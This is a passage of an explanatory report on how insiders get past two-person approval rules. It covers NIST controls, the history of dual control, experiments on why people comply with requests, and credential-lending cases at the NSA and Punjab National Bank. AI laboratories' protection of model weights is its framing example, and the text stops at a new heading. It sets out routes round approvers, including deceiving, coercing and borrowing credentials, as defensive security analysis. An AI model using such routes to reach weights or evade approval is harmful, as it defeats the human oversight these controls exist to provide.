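# Insider social engineering against two-person approval in AI laboratories, banks and defence

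## What two-person approval is and what it can stop

An engineer at an AI laboratory needs to move a model onto new machines, which means copying its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The engineer's own account cannot read them, so the engineer requests four hours of access, gives a brief reason, and asks a colleague to approve it. The colleague reads the request and clicks a button, and the system gives the engineer access. The laboratory wants a second person involved because anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without its developer's safeguards.

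Two-person approval is a rule that a sensitive action goes ahead only if a second authorised person, the approver, consents. The requester is the person, or nowadays the AI agent, asking for the action. Banks use such rules for large payments, and armed forces use them around nuclear weapons. The rules are mainly aimed at insiders, who have legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or people. They should stop an insider acting alone, but an insider who can talk a colleague into approving will get past them without any technical skill. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into granting access or taking an action, instead of breaking technology.

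### One rule under several names

Banks often call two-person approval "maker-checker", because one employee makes the entry and another checks it. Pedersen's historical review for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, *Two-Person Control* (2017), found that finance also classes it as "segregation of duties", while casinos and drug manufacturers call it "dual concurrence". The armed forces call it "two-person control" or the "two-person rule". Technology firms tend to call it "multi-party authorization", a term that also covers approval by more than two people.

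Separation of duties is a wider idea than two-person approval, which applies to one action at a time. It means dividing functions among people so that, for instance, the staff who administer access do not also administer the audits. That example comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose text is reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. A company can divide its functions this way and still let one engineer copy the weights alone.

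NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) provides a standard definition of two-person approval for a single action, under control AC-3(2), "dual authorization". An organisation that adopts the control lists the privileged commands or other actions it covers and enforces dual authorization for them, using mechanisms that "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, in which two or more insiders knowingly break the rule together. Organisations should also weigh the danger of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. A separate control, AC-3(10), allows normal approval to be overridden in such cases, with an audit record of the override. Engineers call this emergency access, or break-glass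 access.

AC-3(2) does not specify what the approver must look at or where the approver's information should come from. Two authorised people satisfy it even if the second has read nothing except the first one's message. NIST did not change the control in a minor release of the catalogue in August 2025. It has also been extending the idea to outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its September 2025 draft of extra requirements for the most valuable of that information listed dual authorization first and named it among the key elements of defence against the most capable and persistent attackers. NIST published the final edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), in May.

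The reasoning behind two-person approval appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for computer security, including separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. An organisation can give the two keys to different people, programs or even organisations, so that one "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is not enough to expose what the lock protects. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

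The claim about deception holds for an outsider, who has to fool two people, but not for an insider who legitimately holds one of the keys and has to fool only the other keyholder.

### How the rule spread

The oldest clear case that Pedersen found dates from 1855. The South-Eastern Railway Company was carrying gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and it kept the keys at opposite ends of the rail journey so that nobody on the train could open the safes. Edward Ager, a career criminal, stole the gold by copying both keys. William Tester, a contact inside the company, supplied a wax impression of the London key. Ager made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

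Bankers turned the practice into written advice half a century later. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association was worried that customers might claim something had vanished from their safe-deposit boxes. A company could defend itself in court if no employee could open a box alone, so the committee advised companies never to keep a renter's key, and to open and close the vault with two people present. It also complained that attendants often took out and replaced boxes while handling both keys, sometimes with the customer out of sight. This let one person open a two-key lock, although nobody was attacking the vaults. The committee put it down to the attendants' "extreme courtesy" or the customers' laziness.

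By 1914 an Illinois company was telling the courts that its boxes could be opened only by the customer and the company acting together. Pedersen found nothing on two-person control between that case and June 1962, when President Kennedy issued a memorandum about permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. An attachment by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed the locks' purposes, the first of which was protection against "an individual psychotic". A 1973 Sandia report said that crews set the codes by having one man enter half and another man enter the other half. Pedersen suggests that other industries copied the banks, which is plausible, though no document shows that they did.

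Air Force rules later required more than the presence of a second person. In a "no-lone zone", where nobody may enter alone, each of the two people must know the task and be able to detect a wrong or unlawful act quickly.

The idea took several forms in computing. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing. ICANN, the body that looks after the internet's naming system, protects a recovery key this way, and at least five people holding shares must take part to rebuild it. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built a stricter system for administrators called ISE-T, for "I See Everything Twice". Two administrators must each make the same change on cloned copies of the machine before it takes effect. When the researchers asked users to plant back doors, every user planted a different one, so no two changes matched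 and the system detected them all. Two colluding administrators could still agree on the same back door beforehand.

Ordinary approval takes far less work than ISE-T. One person makes the change, and the other looks at a description of it and consents. Under ISE-T the second person has to repeat the change, and so must first find out what it is. Ordinary approval takes less work mostly because it skips this step, which leaves the second person knowing less about the change.

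### An approval in six steps

Firms build approval into their software in different ways. Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* treats multi-party authorization, business justifications and temporary access as separate controls. If a firm combined them, the engineer's request for the weights would go through roughly the following steps, each of which depends on something about the people involved.

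1. Request. The engineer asks for a particular kind of access to particular files. The system recognises the engineer by a credential, which is whatever proves identity to a system, such as a password, certificate or physical security key. This assumes that the person using the credential is its owner.
2. Stated reason. The engineer writes down what the access is for. This assumes either that requesters tell the truth or that a false reason will look false to a colleague.
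3. Choice of approver. The software may assign someone, or the engineer may pick from a list. Where the engineer picks, the rule assumes that anyone on the list would judge the request in much the same way, and that requesters do not go looking for the most obliging name.
4. Review. The approver reads the request and decides. This assumes that the approver has the time and knowledge to judge it, and is willing to turn down a colleague.
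5. Time-limited grant. The system opens access for four hours and then closes it. This assumes that the engineer uses those hours for the stated purpose, or that serious harm would take longer. For copying files the second assumption may well be wrong.
6. Record. The system writes an entry in the audit log, a record of who asked for, approved and did what, and when. This assumes that somebody reads the log, and that neither the requester nor the approver can alter it.

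The value of two-person approval comes from the review, which is also the step software can do least to enforce. A program can guarantee that a second account clicked "approve", but not that anybody thought about the request. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of rule a "prescript", which they defined as introducing "an opportunity for human judgment" about the need for access, though the approver may not use that opportunity.

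The value of the approver's judgment depends on the information behind it. In an independent check, the approver gets the facts from a source the requester does not control, for example by looking up the planned migration in another team's schedule. In second-channel verification, also called out-of-band verification, the approver confirms the request through a different channel from the one it came through. An approver who does neither is judging only how believable the engineer's story is.

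### Where an AI laboratory can use it

The obvious use of two-person approval in an AI laboratory is to stop an insider from copying model weights, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a two-party control for this purpose. Insiders can also harm a laboratory in ways other than theft.

Changes to the code that trains a model or enforces its safeguards can do lasting damage even if no files are stolen. Many software teams already have a form of two-person approval for such changes, though they don't think of it as one. In code review, a second person reads a change before it enters the shared codebase or goes into use, and Google classes this practice as a form of multi-party authorization. Changes to a deployed model's instructions, which are ordinary text that the developer places ahead of the user's conversation, also need a second person's review but are easier to overlook.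 An employee can edit these instructions in minutes, and the edit may reach every user at once.

Widening access rights belongs on the list because an engineer who can quietly join the approvers, or grant a second account the right to approve, no longer needs a colleague's approval for anything else on it. Deleting logs belongs there because it removes the evidence that somebody broke the rule. Under a control in NIST's catalogue, which Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION* reproduces in an older wording, an organisation can require two people's approval before anyone moves or deletes audit information. The catalogue also provides for dual authorization over system changes, the destruction of backups and the wiping of storage media.

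### What it stops, and four ways past it

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the checks on software before it runs on the company's internal computing clusters. The checks are meant to limit what employees can do to user data "while acting alone", whether the employee is malicious, an attacker has taken over the employee's account, or somebody granted the access by mistake. Two-person approval works well in all three cases. A lone thief, or someone who has stolen a single password, still needs a second person's consent, and a colleague's review also catches many honest errors.

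Two-person approval begins to fail when the second person consents without judging the request independently. This can happen in four ways, which differ in what the approver knows and wants.

Someone else may be using the approver's credential without the approver knowing about the request. The approver may have lent it to a colleague as a favour, or an attacker may have captured it. One person then controls both approvals, much as the vault attendants of 1904 held both keys, but the log shows two people.

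The requester can also deceive the approver. Every technical part of the system works, but a real, properly authorised person approves a theft that looks like a routine migration.

A third possibility is that the approver is a willing accomplice. NIST, as quoted by STIG Viewer, describes separation of duties as helping to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", which leaves out cases where two people collude. Rotating approvers makes a conspiracy harder to arrange but does not rule it out.

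Finally, someone may coerce the approver. Robbers forced the keyholders at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, and Pedersen describes a more elaborate case at the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. One gang held a bank official's family while another seized his supervisor's home and kidnapped the supervisor's wife. Both men had keys to the vault. The next evening, after their colleagues had gone home, the two men let the robbers in, and the robbers took £26.5 million. Pedersen points out that the early banking documents list honesty and prudence as requirements for employees but don't mention how easily somebody might threaten them.

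Each failure needs a different remedy. Better information would help an approver who has believed a lie, but it would do nothing about an accomplice. A stronger credential stops a thief from impersonating the approver, but it doesn't help when the real approver has decided to approve the request.

Deception deserves the most attention when the requester is a trusted colleague, who already holds one of the two approvals and has to fool only one other person. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that any attempt to fool an employee succeeds one time in ten. An outsider who must fool two employees, each judging independently, succeeds one time in a hundred, while the insider succeeds one time in ten. The rule still gives useful protection against the insider, but only a tenth of what "two people" suggests.

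Even that is probably too optimistic, because one in ten is unlikely to hold when the person asking sits at the next desk. The approver has seen dozens of requests from this engineer, and every one was honest. If one request in ten thousand is malicious, an approver who approves them all will be right 9,999 times and save everyone trouble. Under those conditions, even a diligent and capable approver can start checking less carefully.

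Approvers naturally check whether the requester is a real employee, whether the project exists, and whether people on that team ask for this sort of access. These checks are good at exposing an outsider who has taken over an account, but a dishonest insider can pass them without lying because the job and the project are both real. To catch an insider, the approver has to ask whether this particular piece of work needs the weights today, and the requester is usually the best-informed person available to answer that.

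## Why colleagues agree to requests they should refuse

To act on doubts about a request, an approver must refuse a colleague, delay them, or ask a question that may sound like an accusation. Psychologists have put people in roughly this position since the 1960s. In many of their experiments, most people agreed to a request that they had good reason, and the right, to refuse.

### Authority, routine and hurry

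The early experiment closest to workplace approval took place on hospital wards. Charles Hofling and colleagues published it in 1966, and Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes it. A researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, said he was a doctor, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug that was not on the ward's stock list. None of the nurses had met him. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order. The drug was a placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the 21 nurses who began to comply.

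Interviews after Hofling's experiment, in which nurses followed a doctor's telephone order for an overdose, complicate the usual conclusion that nurses obey doctors. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed the overdose, so their mistake was a failure to check. The rest had noticed it but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that many doctors gave orders by telephone, which was against the rules, and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. When staff break a rule that often, another breach doesn't look like a warning. The caller had also claimed to be in a hurry and promised to sign the paperwork later. Hofling's team varied none of these factors, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the doctor's rank, the hurry or habit.

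In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses, under conditions closer to an ordinary shift. The caller used the name of a real physician the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose. Simply Psychology points out that because three things changed at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The familiar name seems least likely to explain the refusals, since it should have made the order more believable. The more likely explanations are the nurses' knowledge of the drug and the chance to talk to someone other than the caller, and an organisation can give its approvers both.

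However, people may follow a senior person's wrong order even when colleagues are present. Delaloye and colleagues (2020, also described by Simply Psychology) ran a simulated emergency with 48 teams trained to resuscitate children. An actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect drug order, and half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

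Authority has had much less effect in experiments where a stranger merely claims it. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya, Pieters and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people into the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Half of the visitors invoked authority, which made no significant difference. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 related European companies during 2024. Emails that invoked authority did no better than emails that didn't.

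Many people still obey in Stanley Milgram's well-known obedience experiments. In the originals, run in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a shortened version in which 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed every switch.

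These results are consistent if authority works mainly when the requester's role covers the task. Haslam and colleagues found that the experimenter's legitimacy was one of eight factors that influenced obedience. Physicians normally order drugs and experimenters normally give instructions in experiments, but a stranger asking for keys has no such standing. A research lead who asks a teammate to approve access to model weights looks much more like the physician.

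The evidence that urgency makes people comply is weaker than security training implies. Tóth and colleagues found no meaningful link between urgent wording and unsafe clicks, and they suggest that employees have grown used to such wording. In a simulation by Violato and colleagues (2022), 59 students faced a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Those under a heavier mental load were, unexpectedly, more likely to challenge him. Real deadlines may still matter because they take away the time to consult anyone, but a request can get past a busy approver without sounding urgent. The most successful email in the Tóth trial had no urgent wording. It imitated an automatic notice from a work-tracking tool and fooled 36% of the two groups that received it.

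### The discomfort of saying no

Authority cannot explain why people agree to requests from someone with no power over them. In six studies, Flynn and Lake (2008, *If you need help, just ask*) compared how many people agreed to a direct request for help with how many the requesters expected to agree. The requests included filling in a questionnaire, lending a mobile phone and walking the requester to the gym (PsyBlog, *Ask For Help*). Requesters underestimated agreement by as much as half. Flynn and Lake attributed the error to requesters thinking about how much trouble the favour would be and giving too little weight to how unpleasant it is to refuse somebody to their face.

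Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested a request that people had more reason to refuse. An experimenter asked 103 students, one at a time, to hand over their unlocked phones so that the experimenter could search them outside the room. All but three did so. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 complied without hesitating, fewer than ten asked what the search was for, and two voiced unease or an objection. When Sommers and Bohns described the same request to another 100 students, only 28% thought they would comply, and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

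In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns tested whether the students had handed over their phones because they thought they had to. The experimenter told some participants that they could refuse without losing their place or their payment. Most of them understood this, as their later answers showed, but 83% still handed over the phone, compared with 90% of those who were not told. The difference was not statistically significant. Sommers and Bohns concluded that people comply for social reasons and that telling them their rights does little to change this. A laboratory that reminds its approvers they are free to say no is giving them much the same notice, so the reminder may also have little effect.

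A student who briefly lends a phone to a university researcher may be right that nothing bad will happen, which is a fair objection to the argument above. However, an approver makes the same judgement about a colleague who has always been honest.

Forecasts that people will refuse odd requests have a poor record, and the people who design approval rules make the same forecast about approvers. Hofling's team described the telephone order in writing to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse it. In a Dutch survey of academic researchers, nobody expected to install software at the request of an unknown caller, and 3% expected to give a stranger their office key. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of the Dutch experiments from a research centre on security threats, reports that when strangers made those requests of university staff, 40% installed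 the software and 59% gave up the key. In both comparisons, different people made the forecasts and faced the request, and most of Hofling's forecasters were students, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The same problem affects some recent work, including *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026). Its participants answered yes or no to sample calls, which is closer to predicting their behaviour than to taking a real call at work. The fraudulent calls succeeded only 6.6% of the time, against 48.3% for phishing emails, and distrust was the most common reason people gave for answering no.

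Refusing seems easier in writing. In the *Ask in Person* experiments, people who emailed their requests expected more agreement than they got, the reverse of Flynn and Lake's result. This is a modest argument for having approvers answer requests in a queue instead of at their desks with the requester standing there. Written requests still aren't safe, as the phishing trials show.

### Favours and familiar names

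In an experiment reported in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), four students telephoned 48 academic staff at the University of Twente, claimed that their computers had a fault and talked them through a supposed repair that involved installing software. Of the 26 staff who had received no warning, 12 complied. CREST links the result to reciprocity, the feeling that one owes something in return for a favour, because the caller appeared to be helping. This is plausible, but every employee heard the same offer of help, so the experiment can't show whether staff complied out of obligation, because they were worried about their computers or because hanging up felt awkward.

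Tóth and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of appeals to helpfulness, which they varied across 31 email templates. These appeals had the strongest association with unsafe clicks, followed by the appearance of coming from inside the company. Both correlations were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.06, and a handful of templates could account for them. Fewer than one recipient in a hundred fell for the plainest appeal for help, which also appeared to come from inside the company. People seem to respond to a chore that fits their working day, not simply to the word "help".

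A familiar source also matters on the telephone. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, researchers made ten kinds of fraudulent call to 3,000 people at a university. Faking the caller ID made people significantly more likely to reveal their Social Security number. An insider doesn't need to fake a familiar name, and may also have helped the approver with a broken build the week before.

### How long a warning lasts

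Warning employees about social engineering helps at first, but many still comply with requests they should refuse. In the experiment where a stranger asked employees for their keys, Bullée and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of the employees information about social engineering beforehand. Of those who received it, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others.

The telephone experiment measured how quickly the protection fades. Some staff had received a leaflet and a card holder, printed with a reminder to verify requests, either one or two weeks before the call. One of the 11 people in the one-week group complied, but six of the 11 in the two-week group did, a slightly higher rate than among staff who had received no warning.

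With groups that small, a result of one person in 11 could reflect a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. The grouping was also flawed, because the researchers counted people as warned only if they remembered the leaflet and moved those who had forgotten it into the unwarned group. This probably makes the warning look more effective than it was, because people who remember a leaflet may be more careful anyway. It also makes the two-week result more worrying, since all six people who followed the caller's instructions remembered the warning.

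*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), the strongest of the larger trials of phishing training, followed more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system through eight months of simulated attacks. Employees who clicked a bad link saw either one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, only an error message, depending on the group to which they had been randomly assigned. Trained employees failed later tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Failure rates varied far more with the choice of email, from 1.8% for the least effective to 30.8% for the most effective. The yearly security course made no detectable difference. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were more than a year out of date.

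The result was weak partly because few employees read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later attack, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues also review earlier randomised trials, which are little more encouraging. Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training did slightly worse than those who received none. In a later, smaller study, Lain's group found a small benefit, but an email warning of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well, so the value may have come from the reminder rather than the training's content. Scores on knowledge tests return to their starting level after four or five months, or after one month in the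 least favourable study.

Tóth and colleagues are more optimistic. In their trial, anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, and the rate of unsafe actions fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% by the last quarter. Compulsory training may well work better than a page that people can close. But the trial had no untrained group, so employees were compared only with their own earlier results and an industry average, and the emails changed over the year. Ho and colleagues found that failure rates vary widely from one email to the next, so a change in the emails alone could produce a fall of that size.

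The same people also tend to fail repeatedly. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who had clicked in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, against 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Staff who engaged with the page went on to click more than those who dismissed it, perhaps because they had learned that a mistake had no consequences. Pages that urged people to report suspicious messages did better and could largely remove the effect.

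These trials all measured whether people click on a message from an impostor. If training barely helps with that, an organisation should not count on it against a dishonest colleague, whose identity is genuine.

### A known colleague and higher stakes

Most of the requesters in these experiments were strangers, and most of the requests put little at risk. None of the experiments tested a request from a colleague where the loss could be enormous, as it could be at a bank or an AI laboratory.

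There are reasons to expect approvers to refuse more often. People presumably think harder about a model's weights than about a questionnaire, and approvers know that their job is to judge requests, which the students with the phones did not. A colleague is also easier to question than a stranger, because the approver knows roughly what the colleague works on and can ask about it without awkwardness. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew both the physician and the drug, and nearly all of them refused.

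Refusing a colleague is harder than refusing a stranger, because the colleague will still be there tomorrow and may be reviewing the approver's own work. Hofling's nurses described this problem when they talked about annoyed doctors. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when the victim was in the same room or when the experimenter gave orders from a distance. An approver is in the opposite situation, with the requester close by and the victim an organisation, or members of the public who may never learn what happened. Familiarity also removes the suspicion that protects people from strangers, which helps explain why a case like that of Edward Snowden, the contractor who took files from the US National Security Agency, involved people who already worked together.

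High stakes and obvious wrongness don't reliably stop people from agreeing either. Half of the resuscitation teams followed the bad order, even though they believed they were practising to save a child's life. Zhao and Epley's *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* cites experiments in which people agreed even to vandalise a library book more often than requesters expected. Sommers and Bohns's *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024) found that observers still underestimate compliance when the type of search and its consequences change. That result concerns observers' predictions, so it doesn't show that people agree as readily when they have more to lose.

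The disagreement depends largely on whether the approver notices the stakes when the request arrives. Half of the nurses who complied with Hofling's caller did not notice that the dose was dangerous. Policy documents treat access to model weights as a serious matter, but it is routine for someone who approves it several times a week. High stakes probably do protect against a request that looks unusual, but they may offer very little protection against one that looks routine, and familiarity between colleagues then helps the requester. An honest approver is likely to be somewhat harder to fool than a person surprised by a stranger, provided the approver understands the action and has somebody else to ask. Without those two advantages, the approver may well be easier to fool.

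### Making refusal easier

If people agree mainly because refusing is unpleasant, an organisation gains more by making refusal less unpleasant than by telling approvers to be brave. The simplest step is to make questions routine. When every requester has to name the task and explain why it needs this access now, an approver can ask for those facts as a matter of procedure, without accusing anyone. The rule has to cover senior staff and close friends as well, because if approvers question only the requests that feel wrong, every question shows suspicion.

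Approvers also need an option between approving and refusing. A button that returns the request for more information, or passes it to a second reviewer, lets them act on a doubt too vague to defend as a refusal. The requester should not be able to clear that doubt by asking again. Newark and colleagues argue that requesters are often wrong to assume that someone who refused them once will refuse again, so an approver who refuses at first may later agree. If the refusal stays attached to the request, the next person to see it at least knows that somebody objected.

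Support from other people has the best experimental backing as a way to help approvers refuse. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study could talk to colleagues, and Haslam and colleagues list group pressure to disobey among the factors that influenced Milgram's volunteers. In practice, this means naming someone outside the requester's line of management whom an approver can consult within minutes. Managers also need to back reasonable refusals even when the request turns out to be honest, as nearly all requests will, because approvers learn the consequences of refusing from what happens to the first colleague who delays a launch.

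Approvers who get support should still make the decision themselves. In Hofling's experiment, the caller offered to take care of the authorisation himself. According to JoVE, which publishes teaching material on classic experiments, Krackow and Blass found in 1995 that nurses who refused such orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. An approval screen can encourage this sense of responsibility by asking approvers to state, under their own names, what they checked before the system grants the request.

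All of this slows honest work, and staff who wait too long for approval will look for ways round it. If every approval were this demanding, approvers would soon click through the extra questions as mechanically as they once clicked "approve". It makes more sense to require a second person for only a short list of actions, so that approvers have time for the ones that matter and still find each request slightly unusual.

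## How colleagues' credentials are lent or captured

A requester who can sign in as the approver can approve their own request. The real approver never sees the request and so cannot refuse it, yet the system still counts the two-person rule as met.

Using a colleague's credentials defeats two-person approval more completely than deceiving the colleague does. An insider who relies on deception must repeat it for each request, and the colleague may grow suspicious, whereas a borrowed password works for every request until its owner changes it. It also makes the audit log unreliable as evidence. If the insider had acted alone under one name, anyone reading the log could see that the second name was missing. With both names recorded, the entry looks the same as an honest one, and an investigator who becomes suspicious will probably begin by questioning a colleague who never knew about the request.

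It may also be easier to get a colleague to lend a login than to approve a request. An approval screen lists the files and the hours of access, so even a hurried approver has some chance of noticing the risk. Someone who lends a login for ten minutes allows whatever the borrower does in that time, and sees only a colleague who needs help. This is a guess, though the students who handed their unlocked phones to an experimenter gave similarly open-ended access.

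### The certificate at the NSA

Edward Snowden was a contractor at the National Security Agency's site in Hawaii, first as a systems administrator and then as an analyst. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish classified documents he had taken. The firmest evidence about his colleagues' credentials is *Congressional Notification* (2014), a memo to the House Judiciary Committee from Ethan Bauman, the agency's director of legislative affairs.

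Bauman wrote that on 18 June 2013, nine days after Snowden publicly identified himself as the source, a civilian employee confessed to FBI agents that he had let Snowden use his certificate to reach information on the agency's classified network. The certificate was a digital credential that identified the employee to the network. He knew the agency had denied Snowden this access. At Snowden's request, he also entered his password at Snowden's terminal, and Snowden captured it without the employee's knowledge and gained even wider access. According to Bauman, the employee did not know that Snowden meant to disclose anything. The agency revoked the employee's security clearance that November, and he resigned in January 2014.

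The agency had therefore already refused Snowden access. But the refusal applied to his account, and the network checked only whose credential was in use, so one colleague's favour was enough to bypass it. In effect the colleague approved Snowden's access, although nobody had given him that job and no record showed his approval. He may have thought of it as a limited favour, since he typed the password himself, but Snowden no longer needed to ask once he had the password.

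Many accounts of the case give a much larger number of colleagues. The figure comes from a Reuters story of November 2013, which BusinessTech reprinted as *Snowden had help accessing NSA material* (2013). An unnamed source told Reuters that Snowden "may have persuaded" between 20 and 25 fellow workers to give him their logins by saying he needed them for his job as an administrator. Another unnamed source mentioned only a handful of employees, whom the agency had identified, questioned and removed from their assignments.

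Snowden rejected the story in an online question session in January 2014, writing, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers." TIME's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* quotes this reply alongside Bauman's account. Snowden was answering Reuters, since Bauman had not yet written the memo. The memo describes only one colleague, so it is compatible with his denial that he tricked an army of co-workers, but it conflicts with his denial that he stole passwords. Bauman was summarising what an employee had told the FBI, and that account has not been tested at trial.

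The House Intelligence Committee's account falls between the two figures. Its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) concluded that Snowden had asked "several" co-workers for their credentials to obtain information that they could open and he could not. It cited a July 2013 NSA briefing and gave no number. To avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and instead spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) recounts that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the review's conclusions. Bauman also mentioned a service member and a contractor who lost their access in August 2013, but Braun (2014), in *NSA*, points out that he did not disclose what either had done. The public record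 therefore indicates that one colleague admitted lending a credential and that a few others probably lent theirs, while the figure of 20 to 25 rests on one anonymous source.

Snowden also took some material without using colleagues' credentials. According to the committee, he copied files in bulk with tools that administrators used legitimately, and used his own privileges to search other employees' network drives. When a fellow administrator asked why his drive held far more than most people's, he gave an explanation that fitted his job. How much he gained from the borrowed certificate and the captured password is not public.

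### The passwords at Punjab National Bank

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian lender, alleged that two employees at one of its Mumbai branches had been issuing unauthorised guarantees. The guarantees, called letters of undertaking, assured other banks that they could safely lend to companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi. The branch sent them over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), a Reuters report, put the total at about $1.8 billion over seven years. India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) later counted 1,214 fraudulent letters worth about $3.73 billion, presumably including many for loans the companies had repaid.

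The bank's SWIFT messages involved three roles: a maker to enter the message, a verifier to check it and an authoriser to release it. This is nominally stricter than ordinary maker-checker, which has two roles. The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* quotes the CBI's charge sheet on ten letters, worth $28.5 million, that the branch issued in one day. The CBI named Manoj Kharat, a clerk, as both maker and verifier, and Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, as authoriser. If the CBI is right, the system accepted the same person in two of the three roles.

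Firstpost, drawing on court documents and interviews with bank executives, reported that Shetty signed in with passwords that let him send messages and approve them, and that a more junior official could sometimes do the same. The Tribune reported that Shetty had told investigators he illegally obtained a high-level SWIFT password and shared it with other employees and with directors of Modi's company. Shetty was in custody and had not responded publicly when the allegations appeared. Kharat's uncle told Reuters that his nephew was only following orders and did not know what he was doing.

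These accounts describe different failures. If Shetty used Kharat's password, one person acted as two. If Kharat knowingly took part, as the CBI alleges, the two men colluded, and separate passwords would have made no difference. If the uncle is right, Kharat was an honest subordinate who obeyed a superior. The SWIFT log could look the same in all three cases, so the fraud should not be attributed simply to shared passwords.

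Courts have settled little of this so far. In February 2021 a London magistrates' court considering India's request to extradite Modi found a prima facie case that he had conspired to defraud the bank, which means only that there was a case to answer. The Leaflet quotes the judge as satisfied "on one possible view of the evidence" that a court could convict. The High Court in London refused to reopen the extradition case in March 2026. In July India still wanted him for trial, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nirav Modi Extradition on Hold Until Legal Proceedings Conclude* (2026).

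A judge in Mumbai discharged one of the bank's former executive directors in September 2025, finding nothing to show that the director had joined a conspiracy. In the Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), the judge noted that prosecution witnesses had pointed to Shetty and Kharat as "the real perpetrators", but he was deciding the director's application, not trying the other two. He attributed the fraud to missing entries in the bank's ledger system, failed audits, poor information at regional level and incorrect compliance reports, and did not list shared passwords among the causes. At least part of the case was still open in March 2026, when Hindustan Times' *UK court rejects Nirav Modi's plea to reopen extradition case* reported that a former clerk at the bank was also seeking discharge. None of these rulings decides whether anybody at the branch shared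 a password.

In August 2016, India's central bank had warned lenders about a similar fraud and suggested, among other measures, that they consider a third level of authorisation for large transactions. An extra approval helps only if a different person gives it, and where colleagues know one another's passwords, one person may be able to give all three.

Putting the approver in a separate office would probably do more to prevent password sharing. Abizer Diwanji, an accountant at Ernst & Young, told Reuters that most private banks in India required branches to send SWIFT messages through a central office. An approver there does not sit beside the requester or cover for them. Punjab National Bank's response included a rule that only officers could start SWIFT messages, as The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case* reports. The rule excluded clerks, but it would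 not by itself stop one officer from using another's password.

A senior executive at the bank told Reuters that sharing passwords was not best practice but happened anyway. "You do somebody else's work, somebody else does your work," he said. The habit he described was innocent, but a dishonest employee could use it as cover.

### How common lending is, and why people do it

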